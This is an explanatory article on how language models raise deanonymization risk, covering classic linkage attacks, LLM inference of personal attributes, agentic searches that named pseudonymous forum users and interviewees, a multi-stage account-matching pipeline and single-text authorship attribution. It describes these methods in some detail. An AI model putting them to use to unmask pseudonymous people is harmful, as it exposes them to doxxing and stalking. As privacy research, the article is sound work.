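# How language models raise the risk of deanonymization from linked online activity

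## What protects a pseudonym, and how can it be broken?

Deanonymization means connecting a pseudonymous account or an unsigned text to a real person, or to another account of the same person. Privacy researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in datasets without names, such as records of hospital stays or film ratings. For a long time they worried less about people who write on forums under a username, because tracing someone's scattered remarks to a name took hours of skilled reading. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that reading.

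A pseudonym is a lasting name, such as a username, that has no public tie to the person's legal identity. An anonymous text, by contrast, carries no name that links it to the author's other writing. A lasting name lets its owner build a reputation and keep friends, but it also links all their posts to each other. If someone mentions their home town in 2019 and an unusual job in 2024, readers can tell that both facts describe the same person. Anyone who identifies the account's owner then knows who wrote every post on it.

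*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) distinguishes three tasks for an attacker. The first is to identify the person behind an account. For example, someone who dislikes what an account posts may want its owner's name, usually to publish it (doxxing). The second is to find a known person's pseudonymous account, as when a stalker wants to read what a victim writes under another name. The third is to link accounts on two sites that belong to the same user, which need not involve a legal name. The attacker merges the activity into a single profile, so details the user revealed on one account can expose them on the other, even if they were careful there.

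### Practical obscurity

Much of the information that would identify a pseudonymous writer is already public. The writer is protected by the effort needed to find and combine it, which lawyers call practical obscurity. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this idea in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal history. Much of such a file is public record in courthouses, but the Court refused disclosure because it saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of those courthouses might find and a single computerized summary. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reasoned similarly in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) that a search engine's list of results for a person's name joins facts that people could otherwise have connected "only with great difficulty", if at all.

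Whether European data protection law applies to data depends on how much effort re-identification takes. Under Recital 26 (*Not applicable to anonymous data*) of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, a person is identifiable if somebody is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that re-identification typically becomes more likely as techniques improve, and that data once considered anonymous can become personal data again. If linking records becomes cheaper, the legal status of records that have already been released can therefore change.

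### Birth dates and voter lists

A linkage attack matches details in one set of records against details in another. It works because details that are common individually can be rare in combination. The EDPB's example is a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by matching hospital data to a voter list, as her Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts. She bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. The hospital data that many states were giving to researchers and selling to companies had no names, but it often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could join them. Cambridge's five ZIP codes,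 two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, so a voter's combination would often be unique.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together probably single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people.

This famous figure may be too high. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. A rough calculation in the comments on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, using figures quoted from an article, gives a similar result. Multiplying 365 days by two sexes and 78 years of life gives 56,940 combinations for the roughly 25,000 people in a ZIP code. If birth dates are evenly spread, a resident has about a 64% chance of sharing their combination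 with nobody else there. On either estimate, ZIP code, birth date and sex together uniquely identify more than half the country's population.

The precision of the fields matters more than which census is right. When Sweeney replaced the ZIP code with the town, her estimate fell to 53%, and with the county it fell to 18%. Those numbers lend some support to *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, in which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued that Sweeney's results do not discredit the removal of identifying details in general. Publishers can make this attack much less effective by giving less precise dates and places, but they have to know beforehand which fields an attacker will use.

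### Film ratings, and why rare ones count for more

Nobody can know that beforehand with film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The records listed films, star ratings and dates, but not names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record.

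Their algorithm compares the attacker's scraps of knowledge with every record in the dataset. For each film the attacker knows about, it checks whether the record has a similar rating on a similar date. If so, it adds a weight of 1/log(*n*) to the record's score, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated that film. (The version they ran on the Netflix data also graded how close the stars and dates were, which the example below leaves out.) Suppose the attacker knows of three films that the target rated:

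| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight, 1/log₁₀(*n*) | Share of all subscribers who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | about 1 in 5 |
| Lesser-known film | 1,000 | 0.33 | about 1 in 480 |
| Obscure film | 10 | 1.00 | about 1 in 48,000 |

Now take three records. Record A matches on the blockbuster and the lesser-known film and scores 0.53. Record B matches only on the obscure film, scores 1.00, and so outranks A although it shares fewer films with the target. Record C matches on all three and scores 1.53. (A different base for the logarithm would stretch every score equally and leave the order alone.)

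The ranking makes sense because it reflects how far each film narrows the search. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, each of which halves the pool. Knowing that the target rated the blockbuster provides a little over two bits, while knowing that they rated the obscure film provides nearly 16.

The algorithm accepts the record with the best score only if it leads the second-best by enough. It divides the gap between the two scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. In the example, C leads B by 0.53. Nearly all the other records score 0 or 0.20, so the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the lead is more than six times that. If two records had matched on all three films, the lead would have been zero and the algorithm would have picked neither.

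This is a concern for more than just film buffs, because 90% of the subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most rated.

Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 99% of the records using eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, and dates that could be off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. These percentages come from simulations in which they gave the algorithm an imprecise part of a record and checked whether it found that record in the dataset. They also deleted the record and reran the search. When the algorithm had enough information, it usually returned no match, which was correct.

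Their test on outside data was far smaller. Many people post ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), often under their own names. IMDb's terms of use restrict automated collection, so the two researchers tried only a few dozen users. They matched two of them to Netflix records, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. They could not confirm either match, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. They describe the test as a proof of concept that does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. It does show that a match can expose opinions a user has not made public, since one of the two had rated political documentaries on Netflix, and those ratings, which were not on his public IMDb page, pointed to his politics.

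Deanonymizing someone's records can also expose pseudonyms they adopt later. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine a subscriber, Alice, whose viewing history somebody has tied to her name. She opens a new account elsewhere as "Ecila". If Ecila discloses much about the films Alice rated, someone can use the old dataset to link Ecila to Alice.

### Why most forum users escaped, and what language models change

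Both attacks need structured data, in the form of two tables with columns that mean the same thing. The voter list and the hospital file each had a birth date column, and Netflix and IMDb both stored a film, a rating and a date. A forum history has no such columns. Someone who complains about a third night shift in a row on an understaffed ward has revealed their occupation, but a reader has to infer it before it can be entered in a database field. The reader then has to do the same for everyone the account might belong to. Lermen and colleagues give this as the reason why the older attacks were rarely used against pseudonymous accounts. Without structured data, an attack required skilled investigators and a lot of manual work, so people reserved it for high-value targets.

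A language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions. Given a few hundred comments, it can list what they reveal about their author and so fill in the missing columns.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "Works nights on a ward" should be close to "hospital nurse" even though they share no words. Because embeddings are numbers, a computer can quickly search millions of them for the ones closest to any given text.

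An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search, and takes many steps on its own towards a goal. It runs a search, reads the results and decides what to look up next, much as a human investigator would. Lermen and colleagues used language models in all these ways. They say the clues are the same ones a skilled investigator would notice, but using them now costs less.

### Measuring an attack

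The candidate pool is the set of people or accounts the attacker searches for a match. Its size matters because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with 10,000. An attack can also abstain, or name nobody, when no candidate stands out. Precision is the share of the attack's guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of people with a true match in the pool whom it identifies correctly.

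Suppose an attacker has 100 pseudonymous accounts and a pool of 10,000 named people that includes every account's owner. The attack names somebody for 50 accounts and abstains on the rest. If 45 of those names are right, precision is 90% (45 of 50) and recall is 45% (45 of 100). The other five names belong to people who have nothing to do with the accounts. With a more cautious setting, the attack might name only 20 people and get 19 right, which raises precision to 95% but cuts recall to 19%. Because an attacker can trade one for the other, neither number means much alone, and researchers often report recall at a fixed precision. Precision can also fall sharply if the match rate (π), the share of targets with a true match in the pool, is below the 100% assumed here.

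*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a later experiment in which Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of the 579. The project confirmed a precision of 97%, counting nicknames and variants of first names as correct. That makes about 234 correct names, or 40% of the 579. Recall was at least 40%, and higher if some of the 579 appeared in none of the public records, because recall counts only people the attacker could have found.

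### Age checks and identity checks

A pseudonym can be broken without linking any activity if someone already holds a record of who is behind the account, and age checks can create such a record. Age assurance is any method of establishing whether a user is above or below some age, with or without learning who the user is. For example, a site might estimate age from a selfie or accept a digital token that shows only that the holder is over 18. Identity verification establishes who the user is, usually from an official document and often with a photograph of the user's face.

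Age verification and identity verification overlap, because a site can check age by checking identity. The site then learns a user's name and exact birth date, when it only needed to know whether the user was old enough. Mandatory verification laws require services to establish users' age or identity before giving them access. A service may delegate this to a verification provider, a company that runs such checks for many services. If the resulting record contains both the legal name and the username, anyone who obtains it can identify the person behind the pseudonym without having to infer anything.

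## How well can language models match accounts by what people write about?

When no leaked record ties an account to a name, an attacker has to infer facts about the writer from the account's posts, such as their city and occupation, and then find the person or other account that fits those facts. By 2023, researchers had shown that language models could infer such facts. Strong evidence that models can also find the match first appeared in 2026.

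### Inferring facts about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains on a forum about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". The commuter had not meant to reveal a location, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

To test such inferences, Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were fairly certain of, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. Its first guesses matched most often on sex (97.8%) and least often on income (62.5%), with 86.2% matching on location. The researchers estimate that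 GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast. They did not check the labels with the Reddit users, so the percentages measure how closely GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. Those readers had more to work with than GPT-4, because they could see which Reddit community each comment came from and could use a search engine for hard cases.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped the fixed list of attributes. Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches a user's posts in small batches, and one extracts personal details and rates its confidence in each. The last merges the new details into a growing profile and resolves contradictions. The system compiled an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. Fewer than 5% of these users had disclosed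 an explicit identifier, but many had revealed their background and where they lived. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. AutoProfiler had rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 98% of the sample, and the researchers agreed with all of those attributes.

Du and colleagues did little to test whether such a profile leads to a person. They took the ten Reddit users who looked most identifiable and entered their inferred attributes into LinkedIn's search filters by hand. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to a single candidate. In another test, AutoProfiler compiled profiles from tweets with names, places and organizations masked, and GPT-4 used the profiles to name the owners of 92% of the accounts. But the owners were public figures GPT-4 already had information about,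 and the researchers had told it to expect a public figure.

### Agents that search the open web

Lermen and colleagues also had a language model agent search the web to identify the person behind a pseudonymous profile, working from a written summary of the profile.

To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose names they already knew. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and startup founders, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed the users' names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that directly identified them from the summaries, but left in universities, interests, places and the names of colleagues.

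The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and named nobody 86 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. (The published counts add up to 337, one short.) Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, and the researchers think a human investigator could have needed hours.

The agent did less well on Reddit. Among 25 users of academic communities, it identified 13 (52%) and got five wrong, for a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software engineering community, it identified nine (25%) and got one wrong. Once direct identifiers were gone, many career posts mentioned no employer or project that would set their author apart from other software engineers. The percentages are rough because the groups are small.

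Everyone in these tests had at some point connected their account to their real name, so they may have been easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

A dataset from the AI company Anthropic allowed a test on people who had not identified themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. Anthropic had redacted some details.

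Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication. An agent then searched for papers that fitted each description and rated its confidence in every candidate on a five-point scale. Seven interviews produced a match with "very high" confidence. Li compared the methods, findings, timelines and team make-up in these seven transcripts with those in the publications, and accepted six matches. The seventh interview probably described a project still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by many of the same people. An attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes. Some of the six matches were to a thesis, which has only one author. A match to a jointly written paper narrows the search to its authors without showing which of them gave the interview.

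Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and it named 11 of them. The researchers rejected two of these matches because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, which left nine. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they matched almost the same share of the interviews they tried (27%, against Li's 25%), so the extra matches may come mostly from trying more transcripts.

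Nobody has confirmed any of these identifications, because the dataset contains no names to check them against. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own count. In both studies, a person compared the transcript with published work to judge whether they agreed. That check can reveal a contradiction, but a colleague of the right person who worked on the same project might also pass it.

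Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to clarify what participants had agreed to, and as of January 8, 2026 had taken no further action.

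Two later studies searched all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method and kept 53 in which the evidence pointed to one person or a small group. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter test and kept 43, or 3.4%. Its first pass gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the agent had found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business. Wen and Li then repeated the search on the promising cases and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes chance matches, but an agent can still make the same mistake in every run.

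Li and Lermen's team had selected scientists who talked about their research, while the full dataset is mostly people in ordinary jobs, who leave fewer public traces of their work. The drop from about a quarter to 3.4% therefore does not mean the attack had become weaker. Wen and Li also found matches more often among scientists than among the other groups.

Wen and Li had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews, each based on web pages about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit under their own identity, so the correct answers were known. The five best of 15 model configurations correctly identified 47% to 48% of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's supervision. For six configurations, 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence were correct. Averaged over the configurations, confident answers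 correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's research narrows down the candidates much further than a film credit shared with a large cast. The sample consists of people who publicize themselves, so these rates do not apply to internet users in general.

Wen and Li also tested three models without web access, and these identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from their training alone. When two of these models could search, they often guessed a name first and then looked it up.

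Lermen and colleagues argued that memory could not fully explain their results, because matching improved when the models reasoned for longer. Both findings can be true, since memory probably helps an agent find people with a public profile, and reasoning helps it choose among candidates.

### Matching thousands of accounts in four stages

Lermen and colleagues could not tell from the agent tests how much of the success was due to the language model and how much to the search engine it used. They also could not make the agent more or less cautious to see how recall changed with precision. They therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed pool of candidates. It follows the plan of Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, but mostly uses language models to carry out its four stages.

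In the extraction step, a language model condenses each person's posts into a short profile. For Reddit histories, it first discards comments that reveal nothing about their author, then lists traits that are both distinctive and likely to last. The researchers' invented example is a children's nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons and plays roller derby.

**Search.** The attack computes an embedding of every profile and ranks the candidates by the cosine of the angle between their embedding and the target's, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a test on Reddit histories, the correct candidate ranked first only about 60% of the time but was in the top 15 about 80% of the time. Embeddings are therefore good for making a shortlist but much less reliable for picking the match from it.

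In the **Reason** stage, a language model reads the profiles on the shortlist and picks the best match. In two of the three tests described below, a more capable model then judged the chosen pair. Because it looked at only one pair per target, the researchers could let it reason at length. This stage cannot recover a true match that the search left off the shortlist, so recall in the Reddit test could not rise much above 80%.

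By the **calibration** step, the attack has proposed a match for most targets, but some of these matches are wrong. To decide which to trust, the attacker can, for example, have the model give a numerical confidence with each verdict and ignore those below a chosen threshold.

For the Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues instead ranked the proposed matches with a tournament. Each match pairs a target with the candidate chosen for it, and in every contest a small language model picks the more plausible of two matches. Suppose one match links two accounts whose owners both keep ball pythons and play roller derby, and another links two accounts whose owners are both married football fans in London. The model should pick the first match, because far fewer people fit that description.

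Each proposal has a rating, which rises when it wins and falls when it loses. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank entrants from the results of paired contests. If one proposal's rating is higher than another's by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the favourite an 88% chance. Beating a highly rated proposal is therefore stronger evidence than beating a low-rated one. As in a Swiss-system chess tournament, each round pairs proposals with similar ratings, because the outcomes of those contests are least certain.

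The tournament had 15 rounds of about 2,500 contests each, or about 37,500 in all. Comparing all pairs of the roughly 5,000 proposals would have taken about 12.5 million contests. After the last round, the attacker accepts proposals from the top of the ranking down and stops where they become too unreliable. The method needs many targets, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants to identify only one person.

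### Three tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of account and compared it each time with a version of the Netflix algorithm adapted to the same task. In two of the tests, they also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The figures in brackets are for low effort.

| Test | Targets | Candidate pool | Netflix-style method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
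|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% (36.0%) | 54.2% (55.0%) |
| Film communities on Reddit | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% (1.4%) | 8.5% (5.2%) |
| Reddit histories split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

In the LinkedIn test, the attack starts with a known person and looks for their pseudonymous account. At 99% precision, it found the accounts of about 445 of the 987 people (45.1% recall) and named a wrong account for four or five. The reasoning stage accounted for most of the recall, since search alone reached only 4.4%. High reasoning effort helped only when the attack had to be nearly free of errors, and low effort did just as well at 90% precision.

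The 45.1% may be too high, because Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same precision and 89,000 candidates in their analysis of pool size. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% for the Netflix-style method, which compared people on 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

The film test is much closer to the original Netflix attack. The researchers took people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. A language model turned the posts into film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and the attack had to match the accounts using only this data. It usually failed, mainly because the accounts had so few films in common. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both accounts. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of the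 users with one film in common, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Someone's second account for the same hobby therefore becomes much easier to link to the first as the overlap between their subjects grows.

For the remaining test, the researchers split each user's Reddit history into an earlier and a later half and removed the year in between, so that the halves would not discuss the same news. Each half had at least 100 comments. This resembles someone abandoning an account and starting again under a new name. The attack had to find each target's later half among 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of them from people who were not targets.

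At 90% precision, search alone found 38.3% of the later halves. Letting a model choose from the shortlist raised this to 47.8%, and adding the tournament raised it to 67.3%. On the film matches, however, the tournament cut recall at 90% precision by more than half. The researchers had already used a strong model at high effort to judge those matches, and the tournament replaced its confidence scores with a weaker model's preferences.

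The paper's abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision" without naming the test. The figure could refer to the split-history test, which reached 67.3%, or to the LinkedIn test, which reached 68.3% but only when the researchers reduced the pool to 1,000 accounts. When the pool held all 89,000 accounts, recall for finding a named person's account was about 54% at the same precision, so the 68% figure does not apply to a search of that size.

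### Why the older method did so badly

Language models' advantage over the Netflix-style method depends on the data, so that method's near-zero scores don't mean that the models are hundreds of times better at matching records in general. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using the original Netflix ratings. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers, took two to eight ratings from a subscriber's record, and blurred them by changing some of the star ratings and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. An agent then had to find the record that the ratings came from. It could write and run code, but it had only general instructions to compare films, stars, dates and overall patterns, and no ready-made scoring formula.

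With eight ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, about as often as the older algorithm (98.3%). With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time and the algorithm 56.0%. Part of that gap arose because the test shifted dates by up to 21 days, while the algorithm ignored dates more than 14 days off. When Ko and colleagues widened the window to 21 days, the algorithm reached 60.2%. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged only 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples.

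The older algorithm still works well on the kind of table it was designed for. In the tests by Lermen and colleagues, it had to work from ratings that a language model had guessed from the tone of a comment, or from a bare list of the communities where someone had posted. The language models could use far more of what people wrote. In the published illustration of the film test, for instance, the model matches two accounts because both praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene. Most pseudonymous accounts consist of remarks like these, so the large gap between the two methods is relevant to them, even though it would shrink on tidier data.

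Ko and colleagues confirm that an agent can carry out a linkage attack without a specially designed algorithm. They did not repeat the LinkedIn or Reddit tests. Outsiders would find it hard to replicate these tests exactly because Lermen and colleagues have withheld their code and data to prevent misuse.

### What happens in larger pools

An attacker may have to search far more than 89,000 accounts. To see how recall falls as the pool grows, Lermen and colleagues reran the LinkedIn test on smaller samples of the Hacker News accounts and extrapolated the trend to larger pools. All figures are for 90% precision and high reasoning effort.

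| Accounts in the pool | Search only | Search and reasoning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% | measured |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% | measured |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% | measured |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% | measured |
| 1 million | 12.1% | 45.1% | extrapolated |
| 100 million | 0% | 27.4% | extrapolated |

(The 55.2% differs slightly from the 54.2% that the researchers report for high effort in their main results.)

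When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the full attack's recall fell by only 13 percentage points. The researchers fitted the line recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*) to their measurements, where *N* is the number of accounts. On this line, recall falls by about nine points with each tenfold increase in the pool, compared with about 14 for search alone. A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target, and a model that reads the profiles can tell many of them apart even when their embeddings are almost equally close.

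For the split Reddit histories, the same kind of extrapolation gives a recall of about 35% with a million candidates. The largest pool the researchers measured had 10,000 candidates, so this estimate assumes that the trend continues over a hundredfold increase. They call it coarse and advise large margins of error. The LinkedIn estimate for a million accounts is safer because that pool is only about eleven times larger than the largest one measured. The estimate for 100 million accounts is for a pool more than a thousand times larger, and the measurements don't show that the trend continues that far. Both trends also assume that every target has an account in the pool, which a real attacker usually cannot know.

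## Can a model name the author of a single text?

The attacks described so far needed many posts by one person, and either the open web or a pool of candidates to search for a match. In 2026 a few writers, and then a large study, found that the newest language models can often name the author of a single unsigned text without any of these. The models use what they learned about the writer in training. Some of the clues are writing habits that statisticians were already counting in the 1960s.

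### Stylometry before language models

Stylometry means identifying an author from measurable writing habits. Its modern form dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published these essays under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788, and Hamilton and Madison had both claimed some of them. Both men wrote about the same subject in much the same formal prose, so Mosteller and Wallace compared how often each used ordinary words such as "upon", and concluded that Madison had written the disputed essays.

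Linguists call these function words. They hold a sentence together but reveal little about its subject, and most people choose them without thinking. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers behind the Netflix attack, gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable (*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, 2012). How often someone uses one rather than the other typically provides less than one bit of information about who they are. Picking one writer out of 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits, so a method has to combine many such habits.

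Other methods count short sequences of characters, such as every run of three characters, including spaces and punctuation marks. The counts reflect habits like British "-our" spellings, favourite word endings or typing two spaces after a full stop, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

Once a program has counted such features, it needs a measure of how far apart two texts are. A common one is Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002. It takes the most common words in a collection and expresses each writer's use of a word as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. Otherwise very frequent words such as "the" would drown out the rest. Delta is the average gap between two texts over all *n* words:

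Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

Here is an invented example with three words, where real comparisons use a hundred or more:

| Word | Unsigned text | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| because | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| since | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Delta from the unsigned text | | 0.27 | 1.47 |

Writer A is much closer, and is the better guess if the author is one of the two.

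For decades researchers used such methods on small groups of suspects. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of authors a program could tell apart by style from about 300 to 100,000. They collected 100,000 blogs and reduced each post to about 1,200 features, including function words, words in capitals and grammatical structures. Then they removed three posts from a blog and had the program work out which blog the posts came from.

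The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts. The correct blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. When the program had 40 to 50 other posts by an author to learn from, its accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%, about twice the average. The program could also decline to guess, based on a measure much like the gap between the best and second-best scores in the Netflix attack. With this option, more than 80% of the guesses it made were correct, and it still identified 10% of the authors.

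### Why researchers tried to ignore the topic

Most blogs keep to a few subjects, so a program that counted every word could match three posts about sourdough to a baking blog by topic alone. But it would fail if the baker published anonymous political opinions somewhere else, which was the kind of case that worried privacy researchers. Topic was therefore a confound, because a correct match could be mistaken for evidence that the program had recognized the author's style.

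Narayanan and colleagues dealt with this by counting only function words and stripping out signatures. For each of about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, they also removed one blog and searched for the other among the 99,999 that remained. Accuracy fell from 20% to about 12%. PAN is a series of competitions in which research teams test their programs on the same texts. In 2018 its organizers used fan fiction, with the unsigned stories set in one fictional world and each candidate's known stories set in others, so that a program could not identify writers by the world they wrote about.

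An attacker can use content as well as style. Narayanan pointed out that someone with a shortlist of 20 authors could then compare their topics or locations by hand. Language models use style and content together from the start, which makes them better at naming authors but makes it harder to establish why they succeed.

### How a name can come out of training

A stylometric program needs samples of each candidate's writing, but a language model may not need to be given any because its training data probably already includes some. That data includes articles with bylines and forum threads with a username beside every comment. A model that learns to predict the words after a name also learns what that person tends to write about and how they write. It can sometimes name the person who wrote a text that wasn't in its training data, as long as the data included other writing by them.

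In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, named her when she gave it unpublished writing and asked who had written it. It did so from 125 words of a draft about a television comedy, a pupil's progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT named her from two of the five texts. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, had similar results with her own unpublished texts. Claude needed 1,132 words of a science fiction novel to name her, but fewer words of a eulogy for her mother.

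Piper's readers suggested ways the tests could mislead. One reader at first got other names from Claude, then noticed that most were on a list of favourite writers in the account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. Piper had guarded against such leaks by using a private mode, a friend's computer and a direct connection to the model without the chat app. Another reader suspected that Claude named Piper because she is known for playing this guessing game with AI models, which would make her a likely guess for any text that sounded a little like hers. A few tests on well-known journalists cannot rule that out.

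### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 18,677 texts. A model received each text and had to name the author, list its evidence and state its confidence. It had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

Most of the texts were reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers review each paper before a conference accepts it, and the paper's authors do not learn who the reviewers are. Nobody had published these 15,136 reviews or the names of the 3,342 people who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's researchers, had access because he had helped run the conference's review process. He carried out this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

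The other texts were private reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files, signed reviews published by journals, recent papers on language processing, short fiction and Reddit comments. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows the share of texts for which each model named the right author.

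| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 398 other private reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 120 papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| 206 stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1,559 published reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

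In the ICML figures, a name counts as correct even if the first name is abbreviated or a middle name is missing or added. If the name has to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scores 50.2% instead of 55.5%. For papers, naming any one co-author counts as correct. Models score low on the published reviews partly because a detector labelled about half of them as AI-written, and models rarely named the reviewers behind those.

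Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could also consult the list of reviewers on the conference's website. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the list's 3,672 names, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the best possible score was 84.1%. The model therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

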